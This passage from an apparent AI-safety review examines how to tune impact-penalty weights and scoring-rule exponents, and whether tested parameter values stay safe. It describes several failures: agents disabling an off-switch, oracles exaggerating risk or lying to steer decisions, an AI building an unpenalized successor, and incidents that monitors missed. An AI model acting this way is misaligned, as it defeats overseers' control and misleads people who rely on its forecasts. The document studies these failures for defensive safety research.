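Relative reachability penalizes greater damage more heavily, but the penalty can level off quickly. Suppose a room has ten vases that nobody can mend, every combination of broken and intact vases is possible, and γ = 1. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25, and breaking all ten gives a total of 0.999. Suppose also that each broken vase saves the system time worth 0.1 points. If λ is 0.3, breaking one vase gains 0.1 points but loses 0.15, so the system won't break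 just one. Breaking all ten gains 1 point and loses only about 0.3, so the system still benefits from doing that. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which might help, but then someone has to choose or learn those weights too.

The baseline also affects behavior. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the system has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because the customer can't undo eating it. In another test world, the system earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. If the baseline is the world in which the system never acted, the system can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have broken in that world.

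The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. To catch delayed effects, the system also predicts what would happen if it did nothing afterward. This baseline works badly when doing nothing is dangerous. On a winding road, a driverless car would crash if the system stopped steering, and the crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the system gets no penalty for spilling it.

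### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes actions that change how well the system could pursue other goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the system a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the system estimates the most reward it could earn after taking an action and the most it could earn after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences.

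The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so the scaled penalty is the sum divided by a scaling term, usually the total the system could earn on all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. For example, suppose the system could earn 10 and 6 on two auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and an action changes these to 4 and 9. The differences are 6 and 3, so the scaled penalty is 9/16, or about 0.56. At λ = 0.67, this subtracts about 0.38 points from the task reward. Doubling all the auxiliary rewards would double both the 9 and the 16, leaving the penalty unchanged.

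Scaling makes a value of λ mean roughly the same thing in different environments, but only if their task rewards are on the same scale. Turner and colleagues prove that, as with β, doubling the task reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving λ.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If people are about to switch a system off, disabling the switch increases what the system could achieve, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage the system from disabling it.

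### What happened when researchers varied λ

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, where a simulated agent moves between squares. The unwanted side effects included pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling an off-switch. In the crate world, the agent caused side effects when the penalty's weight, λ, was low. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal in any world. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero and made the scaled penalty 1. The goal's reward was also 1, so the total was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

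A simple version of AUP, which compared only the immediate results of acting and doing nothing, disabled the off-switch unless λ was above 1, and at those values it couldn't finish the crate task. Tuning λ couldn't solve both problems, but changing the measure to predict nine steps ahead did. That version passed all five tests at λ = 0.67.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each of their gridworlds. They kept the weight that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent, which represented the designer's true preferences. Their results, like those of Laidlaw and colleagues, therefore show only what each penalty can do when true value guides the choice of weight. Even with the best weight, the simpler reachability measure failed in their crate world, because it gave the maximum penalty for pushing the crate in any direction.

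These worlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. According to the paper, relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using a single auxiliary reward learned from random exploration. The agent had to build or remove certain patterns, and the side effects were changes to fragile green cells, which its task reward ignored. The penalty had no scaling term, so its values of λ aren't comparable with those from the gridworlds. The researchers tuned their settings on the first task in the table and used them on all four.

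| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 28% | Higher |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The same settings reduced side effects on every task, but by very different amounts. A designer who had seen only the first task would have expected AUP to give much more protection on the last one than it did.

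A separate sweep on the first task tested values of λ from 0.1 to 5. At 0.1, the usual final value, the agent kept 98% of the reward with just over half the side effects. It became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at still higher values, so it went from useful work to not moving over a fairly short range.

Turner and colleagues also had to raise λ gradually during training, starting from 0.001, because an agent that faces a large penalty too early settles on doing nothing. This is reasonable in a simulator, where breaking things does no harm, but in the real world the agent would do most of its early learning with almost no protection against damage.

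A recent test shows that the right λ can also change while a system is running. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) used an agent that crosses a grid, where entering a square harms any animals there. Animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. They compared AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2 with a version that adjusted λ based on observed harm. Harm occurred in about 22.5% of steps with the fixed λ and 22.9% with the adjusted one, but the adjusted version earned more task reward (70 versus 62).

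In sample runs of 70 steps, the agent with a fixed weight caused more harm in summer than the agent with an adjusted λ (88 against 61) and less in winter (19 against 55), when it once waited for 33 steps in a row. The fixed weight led to slightly less harm over both seasons, so the advantage of adjusting λ was mainly that the agent got more done.

### Lowering λ until the system acts

A designer can start with a λ so large that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. This has an advantage over tuning β by proxy reward because the search starts from safe values. Turner and colleagues suggest, based on their gridworld experiments, that lowering λ this way reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

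Armstrong and Levinstein had already described this procedure and thought it didn't seem especially safe. Designers know too little about the right weight to know how fast to lower it. They might lower it a million times while the system still does nothing, and the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one.

Their more serious objection is that there may be no safe range. If an AI visibly does anything, people may report and discuss it, and this could affect economic policy or the development of AI. A system that predicts these effects would count them as impact. Perhaps every useful action then has a large impact, and the only choices are doing nothing and doing something dangerous.

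A safe range can be empty even when a fairly low-impact plan exists. Suppose a system has three options. Doing nothing has a task reward of 0 and an impact of 0, a safe plan has a reward of 5 and an impact of 4, and a dangerous plan has a reward of 10 and an impact of 7. The table gives the total for each option as λ falls.

| λ | Nothing | Safe plan | Dangerous plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
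| 2 | 0 | −3 | −4 | Nothing |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | Nothing |
| 1.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | Dangerous plan |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | Dangerous plan |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 6.5 | Dangerous plan |

The dangerous plan beats doing nothing once λ is below 10/7, or about 1.43. The safe plan doesn't beat doing nothing until λ is below 1.25, when the dangerous plan already beats both. No value of λ selects the safe plan, so lowering λ in smaller steps doesn't help. The designer sees the system do nothing until it carries out the dangerous plan.

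Now suppose the safe plan's impact is 3 instead of 4. It beats doing nothing when λ is below 5/3, or about 1.67, and beats the dangerous plan when λ is above 1.25, so it wins for any λ between those values. A designer who halves λ from 4 to 2 to 1 still misses this range. Cutting λ by less than a quarter at each step guarantees at least one setting inside the range, but a designer who doesn't know the range's width can't tell that these steps are small enough.

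### Why the penalty skips the safe plan

A linear penalty subtracts the same amount from a plan's reward for every unit of impact. If we plot each plan's reward against its impact, the penalty can select only plans on the upper edge of the plot, the edge a string would follow if stretched over the top of all the points. At an impact of 4, the straight line from doing nothing to the dangerous plan has a height of about 5.7. The safe plan's reward is only 5, so it lies below the line and no weight can select it. If the safe plan's impact were 3, it would lie above the line, which has a height of about 4.3 there.

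We can see why a plan below the line can never win by comparing the safe plan with a lottery that picks the dangerous plan with probability 4/7 and otherwise does nothing. Both have an average impact of 4, so their average penalties are equal at every λ. The lottery's average reward is about 5.7, which makes its average total about 0.7 higher than the safe plan's. A lottery's average can't be higher than its best outcome, so at every λ at least one of the dangerous plan and doing nothing must also beat the safe plan.

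The same problem arises with the ten vases. Each additional broken vase adds less penalty than the one before but saves the same amount of time. As λ falls past about 1, the best plan changes from breaking no vases to breaking all ten, and no value of λ makes the system break only one or two.

Errors in the task reward can also eliminate the safe range. Suppose the safe plan has an impact of 3, and the task reward overrates the dangerous plan, giving it 100 points instead of 10. The system then prefers the dangerous plan to doing nothing whenever λ is below about 14.3, and the safe plan is never best. Bounding the reward has the opposite effect. In the original example, where the safe plan has an impact of 4, capping the reward at 6 would leave the safe plan with 5 points and the dangerous plan with 6. Any λ between about 0.33 and 1.25 would then select the safe plan. This is a strong argument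 for the bound Armstrong and Levinstein recommend, at least for tasks where moderate success is good enough.

In the original example, any hard limit on impact from 4 up to just under 7 would make the safe plan the best one allowed, even without a cap and however much the task reward overrates the dangerous plan. A designer could start with a limit of 0 and raise it in small steps, and the system would reach the safe plan before the dangerous one. But the designer has to know where to stop, which again depends on the impact of the mildest disaster. If the designer finds the safe plan's results disappointing and raises the limit to 7, the system picks the dangerous plan.

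The limit also has to apply to each plan separately. A limit of 4 on average impact alone would allow the lottery, which picks the dangerous plan more than half the time.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that designers can think of λ as the Lagrange multiplier for an implied limit on impact. This can make λ easier to interpret, but not every limit has a matching λ. In the original example, limiting each plan's impact to 5 selects the safe plan, but no value of λ does.

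### When a different λ can't help

Lindner and colleagues also note that λ usually has to convert units, because impact and task reward may measure different things. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. When the units differ, a designer with a sensible belief about this still can't turn it into a value for λ without knowing how much task reward a unit of impact is worth.

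Some environments are so sensitive that ordinary actions have large effects. Moving around can slightly disturb the air, which can eventually change the weather. If the measure compares one predicted future with another, nearly every action seems to have a large impact, and the system does nothing unless λ is small. But with a small λ, it may also accept serious damage, because the measure doesn't distinguish a different pattern of rain from a hurricane the system caused. In the earlier formula, harmless plans have an impact I close to C, which leaves little or no room for λ between M/C and r/I.

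Better prediction makes this worse. A system with a powerful physics simulator accounts for more of the distant effects of its actions than one with a crude model of the world, which overlooks most of them. A λ that gave useful behavior in one system could therefore stop its more capable successor from acting. Lindner and colleagues advise against solving this by limiting prediction, since a system needs to foresee side effects to avoid them.

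The paper's clearest example is a chemical plant run by an AI system. The system's reward is the production rate minus λ times the mass of waste released. Some of the reactions it can choose produce toxic waste, and others produce harmless waste such as oxygen. Suppose one reaction makes 100 units of product with 10 kilograms of toxic waste, and another makes 100 units with 12 kilograms of oxygen. The toxic reaction scores higher at every positive λ because its waste weighs less. The plant releases toxic waste if λ is below 10 and shuts down if λ is above 10.

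A hard limit doesn't fix this example either. A limit of 10 kilograms forbids the oxygen reaction and permits the toxic one, and a limit of 12 or more leaves the system indifferent between them. The designer has to change the measure because it treats all waste alike.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would count as trivial by comparison. The paper also discusses a loophole in measures like AUP, which cover only the system's own abilities. A system penalized for becoming more powerful could build a second system, outside its control, that gains the power instead. A larger λ wouldn't close the loophole if building the second system carried almost no penalty.

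### Replies from defenders of impact measures

Defenders reply that the three-plan example gives the dangerous plan an impact unrealistically close to the safe one's. A good measure should give disasters far more impact than useful work. The condition derived earlier, that M/C is less than r/I, holds whenever the ratio of impacts, C/I, is greater than the ratio of rewards, M/r. If a useful plan earns half the maximum reward, every disaster must have more than twice that plan's impact. The impact ratio in the example was 7 to 4, which is too small, but with a safe plan of impact 3 it was 7 to 3, which is just enough.

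If every disaster had at least ten times the impact of a useful plan that earned half the maximum, the safe range would cover at least a factor of five in λ. Lowering λ by 10% at a time would then be cautious enough, provided it started high enough. This is a good answer to the claim that λ is hopeless to tune, because designers can argue about a ratio of impacts more easily than about λ itself. But they still have to justify the ratio for disasters nobody has thought of. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. Assuming a minimum impact for each disaster caused by a single system doesn't rule this out.

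AUP's defenders argue that the ratio might be large because catastrophes usually require a system to gain a lot of power, and a change in power affects its ability to pursue almost any goal. The experiments give this some support. Five random auxiliary rewards, unrelated to crates or people, were enough in the gridworld that Turner and colleagues examined most closely, and one was enough in SafeLife. However, using four or eight in SafeLife gave surprisingly poor results, which Turner and colleagues could not explain.

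*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* takes a related position on the orbit problem. It argues that impact depends on whether people become less able to get what they want, not on how much the physical world changes, so designers shouldn't try to list the changes that matter. In the discussion of the essay, a reader objects that a system might distract a driver who was about to notice a cliff, because noticing it would lower the driver's estimate of how well things could go. The author concedes that the formal definitions aren't yet good enough to serve as a system's explicit objective, and presents AUP as a way around this, since it penalizes behavior that would leave people catastrophically less able to get what they want.

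For sensitive environments, Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single predicted futures. If the weather is unpredictable whether or not the system moves, the range of likely weather is nearly the same either way, so moving carries little penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's measures already compare probabilities, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of them in 2021.

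If the safe range is empty, Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the effect the designers want from the penalty. People can often say exactly what they want even when they can't list the harms they fear. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and without the AI, the recommendation would be random. The designers compare worlds with and without the AI, but only those in which the recommended stock turns out to be the best performer. Picking the best stock then adds no impact, so they can keep the weight on all other effects very high. This works for goals that could be achieved by luck. But if the designers exempt a message that the AI sends to people, the penalty doesn't protect against a dangerous message.

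## The exponent in a scoring rule for predictors

Impact penalties apply to systems that act. Some researchers would instead build an AI that only makes predictions, which they call an oracle. An oracle can still change the world, because people act on its predictions. Its designers therefore need to reward accurate predictions without rewarding the oracle for steering events. One way to do this depends on an exponent, K, that the designers set in advance.

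### Why scoring rules reward honesty

A scoring rule grades a forecast by comparing the reported probability with what happened. The quadratic rule gives 1 minus twice the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't.

If the event really has a 70% chance, that forecast averages 0.58, while a forecast of 90% averages only 0.50. In general, a report that is off by d lowers the average score by 2d², so an honest report scores best on average. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The logarithmic rule, whose score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Developers use the same rule to train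 language models to predict text.

This argument assumes that the true probability stays at 70% whatever the forecaster says. An honest forecaster averages 0.98 on an event with a 99% chance but only 0.50 on a coin toss. The forecaster usually can't change how predictable an event is, but if the forecast affects the event, the forecaster can also score better by making the event more predictable.

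### Forecasts that change the outcome

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

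A forecast of 10% leads to a 10% chance of a run, and forecasts of 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling in the same way. Each is a fixed point of f. Other forecasts are wrong once people have read them. For example, a forecast of 30% leads to about a 25% chance of a run.

Social scientists argued for decades about whether a public forecast could be correct. Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved in 1954 that a correct forecast exists if people's reactions change continuously with the forecast.

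A correct forecast may not score best. In the bank example, correct forecasts of 10% and 90% both average 0.82 under the quadratic rule. A forecast of 100% averages 0.89, because it raises the chance of a run to 94.6%. The highest-scoring oracle therefore exaggerates the risk and makes a run more likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that switching to another strictly proper rule can't remove the problem. For every such rule, there are cases where only one fixed point exists and some other report scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the best report is almost never exactly accurate unless it is at the edge of the range, such as 0% or 100%. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where the user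 can audit the forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues allow a much wider range of reactions than Chan does.

### How the exponent limits the error

For a yes-or-no question, we can derive the size of the error in a few lines. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the true probability is p, and let g(p) be the slope of G. Under a proper rule, G is convex, and the expected score of a report p when the true probability is q is

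G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

This is the height at q of the line that touches G at p. A convex curve never falls below such a line, which is why honesty is best when q is fixed. If the forecast affects the outcome, q is f(p), and the slope of the expected score is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

At the best report this slope is zero, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, f′(p) is the rate at which the forecast moves the outcome, and the designer controls only g(p)/g′(p). If the size of that rate never exceeds L, the error is at most L|g(p)/g′(p)|. The same bound holds if the best report is 0 or 1. For the quadratic rule, the ratio is p − 1/2, so the error can be as large as L/2.

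The designer can make the ratio small everywhere by choosing g(p) = exp(Kp). Then g′(p) is K times g(p), and the error is at most L/K. Accuracy of ε therefore requires K to be at least L/ε.

Oesterheld and colleagues measure error as the Euclidean distance between the reported and true probabilities of both outcomes, which is √2 times the error in either probability. Their bound on this distance is √2·L/K, so guaranteeing an error of at most ε requires K = √2·L/ε. The proof gives K = L/(√2·ε), apparently by mistake, since that value only guarantees an error of at most 2ε.

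The designer doesn't know L. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the predictor knows f and the designer doesn't. The designer can see what followed the published forecast, but not what would have followed a different one. L also depends on the sharpest reaction anywhere in the range of forecasts, even if most readers barely respond. If regulators step in whenever the forecast passes 50%, the chance of a run may jump at that point. If it does, L is infinite and no exponent is large enough.

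### The price of a large exponent

Under the exponential rule, the penalty for overstating a probability by a given amount is exp(Kp) times a constant, where p is the true probability. The penalty is therefore exp(K/6) times as large near 2/3 as near 1/2. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, K is 50 and the ratio is about 4,200. With L = 1, K is 100 and the ratio is about 17 million.

| Rule | Largest error, L = 0.5 | Largest error, L = 1 | Cost of a mistake near 2/3, relative to 1/2 |
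|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| Exponential, K = 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Exponential, K = 50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4,200 |
| Exponential, K = 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 17 million |

Suppose a company pays a human forecaster by the rule with K = 50, and a small mistake near 50% costs the forecaster one cent. The same mistake costs about $42 near 67% and nearly $5 million near 90%. An AI trained on this rule would learn mostly from questions with high probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that it might be much worse at forecasting near 50% than near 67%.

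Underestimating L weakens the accuracy guarantee only in proportion to the mistake. A designer who sets K = 50 for an L of 0.5 gets an error of at most 0.02 instead of 0.01 if L is really 1. The damage can be much worse with a KL penalty, where the exploit's reward appears inside an exponential. With a scoring rule, overestimating L makes the stakes exponentially more uneven. It may be more sensible to start from the stakes. A designer who can tolerate a hundredfold difference in stakes between 1/2 and 2/3 would set K to about 28, which limits the error to 0.036 at L = 1.

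The distance to a fixed point is more sensitive to L. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best report is within L/((1 − L)K) of it. At K = 50, this bound is 0.02 for L = 0.5 and 0.38 for L = 0.95. This matters to a designer who has arranged for the only fixed point to be safe, because a report can be nearly accurate and still be far from that point.

When there are several fixed points, an accurate report may also be a disastrous one. In the bank example, L is about 1.25, so K = 125 guarantees an error of at most 0.01. The best report is then about 91.3%, and the chance of a run is about 90.8%, so the bank will probably fail. If the question instead asks for the probability that the bank avoids a run, the best report is close to 90% and the chance of a run is close to 10%. The exponential rule favors high probabilities, so the outcome depends heavily on how the question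 is worded. For a bank, the designer knows which outcome to prefer, but for many questions that won't be obvious.

### Why other rules don't solve this

The error formula suggests why any accurate rule needs very uneven stakes. To keep the error below ε for every reaction with a rate up to L, g(p)/g′(p) must stay below roughly ε/L, so the slope g must grow at least exponentially in p. If g instead grows in both directions from 1/2, the L/K limit on the error is the same and the stakes vary much less overall, but with K = 50 a mistake near 2/3 is still penalized about 2,100 times as heavily as one near 1/2.

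Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version. For any proper rule that guarantees accuracy ε, the ratio between the highest and lowest penalty for a fixed small mistake grows exponentially in 1/ε, and for a given ε it grows exponentially in L. This holds even for probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4. The bound is loose at ordinary levels of accuracy. With L = 1, the ratio over that range must be at least about 7 for ε = 0.01 and at least about 5 × 10²⁰ for ε = 0.001.

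Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes and any L above zero, there is some level of accuracy that no proper rule can guarantee, however extreme the stakes. With two outcomes, a report can only move up or down, but a third outcome also lets it move along a curve on which honest reports all have the same expected score. Over a short stretch of that curve, misreporting lowers the expected score only slightly. The proof constructs a reaction in which moving along the curve shifts the true probabilities toward ones that score higher, which raises the expected score by more than the misreporting lowers it.

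It is unclear how much error is unavoidable. For small L, the proof shows only that the error must be at least about 0.013 × L, while the quadratic rule with three outcomes guarantees an error of at most about 0.82 × L. A rule with an error between these bounds could still be useful. A designer can also stick to yes-or-no questions, where the exponential rule works.

### How large the errors were in simulations

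Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the quadratic rule in cases where the true probabilities change linearly with the forecast. For yes-or-no questions, the largest errors matched the theoretical limit at slopes up to 0.5. For example, suppose the fixed point is 2/3 and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true chance by 0.4 points. The predictor then scores best by reporting 100%, although the event has only an 80% chance given that report.

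They also generated 1,000 random linear reactions for questions with five outcomes, and abandoned 52 runs that hadn't finished within two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average Euclidean error was 0.100, which is like overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. L correlated fairly weakly with the error, at about 0.31. The fixed point's distance from equal probabilities correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.41.

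In this setting, errors were common and large enough to matter, but usually far below the limit calculated from L. The random reactions weren't based on how people respond to real forecasts, so these averages are weak evidence of what an actual oracle would do.

### Training toward stable forecasts

The incentive to misreport arises when a predictor picks the forecast that will score best after people have reacted to it. Training can instead take the outcomes as given and find the forecast that would have scored best against them. A forecast is performatively stable if it scores best against the outcomes it caused. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, so the designer doesn't need an exponent.

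The simplest procedure is repeated retraining, in which each new forecast equals the probability that resulted from the previous forecast. In the bank example, any starting forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and any above 60% leads to 90%. The procedure doesn't reward moving toward either value, but the starting point can determine whether the bank survives.

L matters here too, because retraining is certain to converge if L is below 1 but may not otherwise. For predictive models in general, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that convergence is guaranteed only if the loss is strongly convex, the loss is smooth, and the data do not react too strongly to the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof that when the data react more strongly than the third condition allows, finding a stable model is PPAD-hard, which makes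 it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which no stable model exists.

The training method also has to ignore the forecast's effect on the outcome. Ordinary gradient training on recorded outcomes does this, because it never calculates how a different forecast would have changed them. Oesterheld and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on the score would bring the incentive back. A search over training settings that keeps whichever model accumulated the best score would also bring it back. Even a model trained without the incentive might pursue a different objective on new questions.

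In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require that the system train on a fixed dataset and that the effects of its own predictions never influence training. Separate code that people can audit controls whether the system releases an answer. They argue that training under these conditions would be unlikely to produce a predictor that causes harm through many coordinated errors, but the argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or misuse.

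Heitzig worries that when several answers are self-consistent, a capable system could choose among them to bring about outcomes it prefers. He proposes an oracle that reports a set of probabilities, determined in advance by a rule. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the set is the interval between the probability without a forecast and the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the bank had a 30% chance of a run without a forecast, the answer would be 10% to 30%. This removes the system's choice but gives people a vaguer answer, and Heitzig acknowledges that proper scoring rules are poorly suited to eliciting sets.

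Asking the oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer would also avoid the choice. Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because the person who asked will read it.

### Dividing the influence or repeating the forecast

A prediction market reduces each forecaster's influence instead of changing the stakes. In the model that Oesterheld and colleagues use, traders submit forecasts, the market publishes a weighted average, and a proper scoring rule scores each trader separately. A trader with weight w can move the outcome only w times as fast as a lone forecaster, so the limit on that trader's error is also multiplied by w. With 100 equally weighted traders, L = 1 and the quadratic rule, each trader's error is at most 0.005. A single forecaster would need an exponential rule with K = 200 for the same guarantee.

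The result assumes that the market is in equilibrium and that all traders know how people will react. One large trader can make the published average wrong even if all the small traders are accurate. A hundred copies of the same AI might coordinate and act as one large trader, which the model doesn't allow for.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, correct the score directly. Under a quadratic rule, the expected penalty for reporting p when the true probability is q is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures the forecast's error, and the second measures the event's unpredictability, which a forecaster can reduce by steering. If the same forecast leads to several independent outcomes, the designer can estimate the second term and subtract it. If a fixed point exists, it then scores best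 however large L is. Two outcomes are enough for an unbiased estimate, but the method can't score a forecast about a single bank that either fails or survives. It also gives every fixed point the same expected score, so Heitzig's concern about the choice among them remains.

### Forecasts that guide decisions

Sometimes a forecast affects the outcome only through one person's decision. Boeken and colleagues give the example of policymakers who impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%. In a simplified version, many cases occur if and only if there is no distancing, so every forecast is wrong. But a forecaster can correctly predict few cases with distancing and many without it. Neither conditional forecast affects its own accuracy, so L is zero for both.

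The forecaster can still influence which action the decision-maker takes. In an example from Othman and Sandholm, one action has a 50% chance of a good result and another has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second, which is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The lie is not discovered because the decision-maker never takes the first action. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that when the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such lies.

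If the decision-maker can assign a number to each outcome's value, the forecaster's score can include it. Boeken and colleagues add a reward for accuracy with a small weight, Δ, which has to be below the smallest difference in expected value between any two actions. Δ is therefore another parameter with a limit the designer may not know. Suppose two actions have expected values of 0.60 and 0.58, and the designer sets Δ to 0.05. If honest forecasts have an average accuracy score of 0.5 for the better action and 1 for the worse one, the total scores are 0.625 and 0.63, so the forecaster gains by steering toward the worse action.

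*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses two or more predictors to avoid having to put values on outcomes. Each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering toward a predictable action benefits them all equally, so the gains cancel. The decision-maker uses the most favorable forecast for each action. In Othman and Sandholm's example, if one predictor gives 20% for the better action and the other honestly gives 50%, the decision-maker still takes that action. The honest predictor then gains about 0.22 points in expectation, and the other loses the same amount.

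Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this scheme, the decision-maker takes the best action and all the predictors are honest about it. Among rules that don't favor particular outcomes, actions or predictors, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. However, the list of actions has to be detailed. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor could still influence the choice of dish.

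In Hudson's experiments, small models predicted the results of eight possible actions, and Hudson deliberately trained them to influence which action the decision-maker chose. With ordinary scoring, the models' forecasts across all the actions improved at first but then became less accurate, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. The experiments partly relaxed this assumption by drawing two different forecasts from the same model, but they didn't test separate predictors with different information.

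## Does a value that passed its tests stay safe?

Suppose a designer has tested several settings of a parameter and kept one that works well without visible harm. The argument that this value will stay safe in use has five premises:

1. The search landed in the safe range.
2. The tests would have shown any serious harm.
3. The value stays right when the developer moves to a stronger model.
4. The system behaves in use as it did in the tests.
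5. Nobody loosens the value later to get better performance.

If one of these is false, the system may still be safe, but the tests no longer show that it is.

### Finding the safe range

A search for a safe value can fail because no safe range exists or because the values tried fall on either side of it. In the three-action example, with the exploit scoring 10, the system reaches a true value of 1.11 only if β is between about 2.6 and 7. A developer who tries 10 and then 1 would miss this range. The system is slightly too cautious to be worth running at 10, and it takes the exploit 6.5% of the time at 1.

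This is easy to fix in a simulator, because the developer sees the exploits and tries a value in between. It's much harder when a single bad value can do lasting damage, for example if lowering λ takes a system straight from doing nothing to carrying out a dangerous plan. So this premise is most believable when mistakes do no lasting damage and the developer searches in small steps and judges the results by something better than the proxy reward.

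### What clean tests can rule out

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which drops below 5% once pn is above 3. So n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 such trials, the system could still fail once in 1,000 uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

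In the three-action example, β = 2 already makes the system worse than the base policy, but the system takes the exploit only about once in 1,200 tries. There is about an 8% chance that the exploit would never appear in 3,000 trials.

Choosing among many settings weakens the result further. Suppose a developer tests 20 settings with 3,000 trials each, and every setting fails once in 1,000 uses on average. Each setting has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one shows none is about 64%. The developer can correct for this by running new trials on the chosen setting, or by raising the bound on the failure rate from 3/n to 6/n. The bound grows slowly with the number of settings (1,000 settings require about 10/n), but it is valid only if the developer counts every setting that anyone tried.

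Failures that nobody recognizes are probably a bigger problem. If graders catch only one failure in ten, the limit rises from 3/n to 30/n, and the developer usually doesn't know what share they catch. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious incident involving Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5. One of the company's monitors would probably have missed it, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Automatic tests can miss failures too. *SpecBench* (2026) scored coding agents on tests they could see and on others they couldn't. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests, and only the hidden ones showed which programs worked.

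The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the system's future uses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched its records for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

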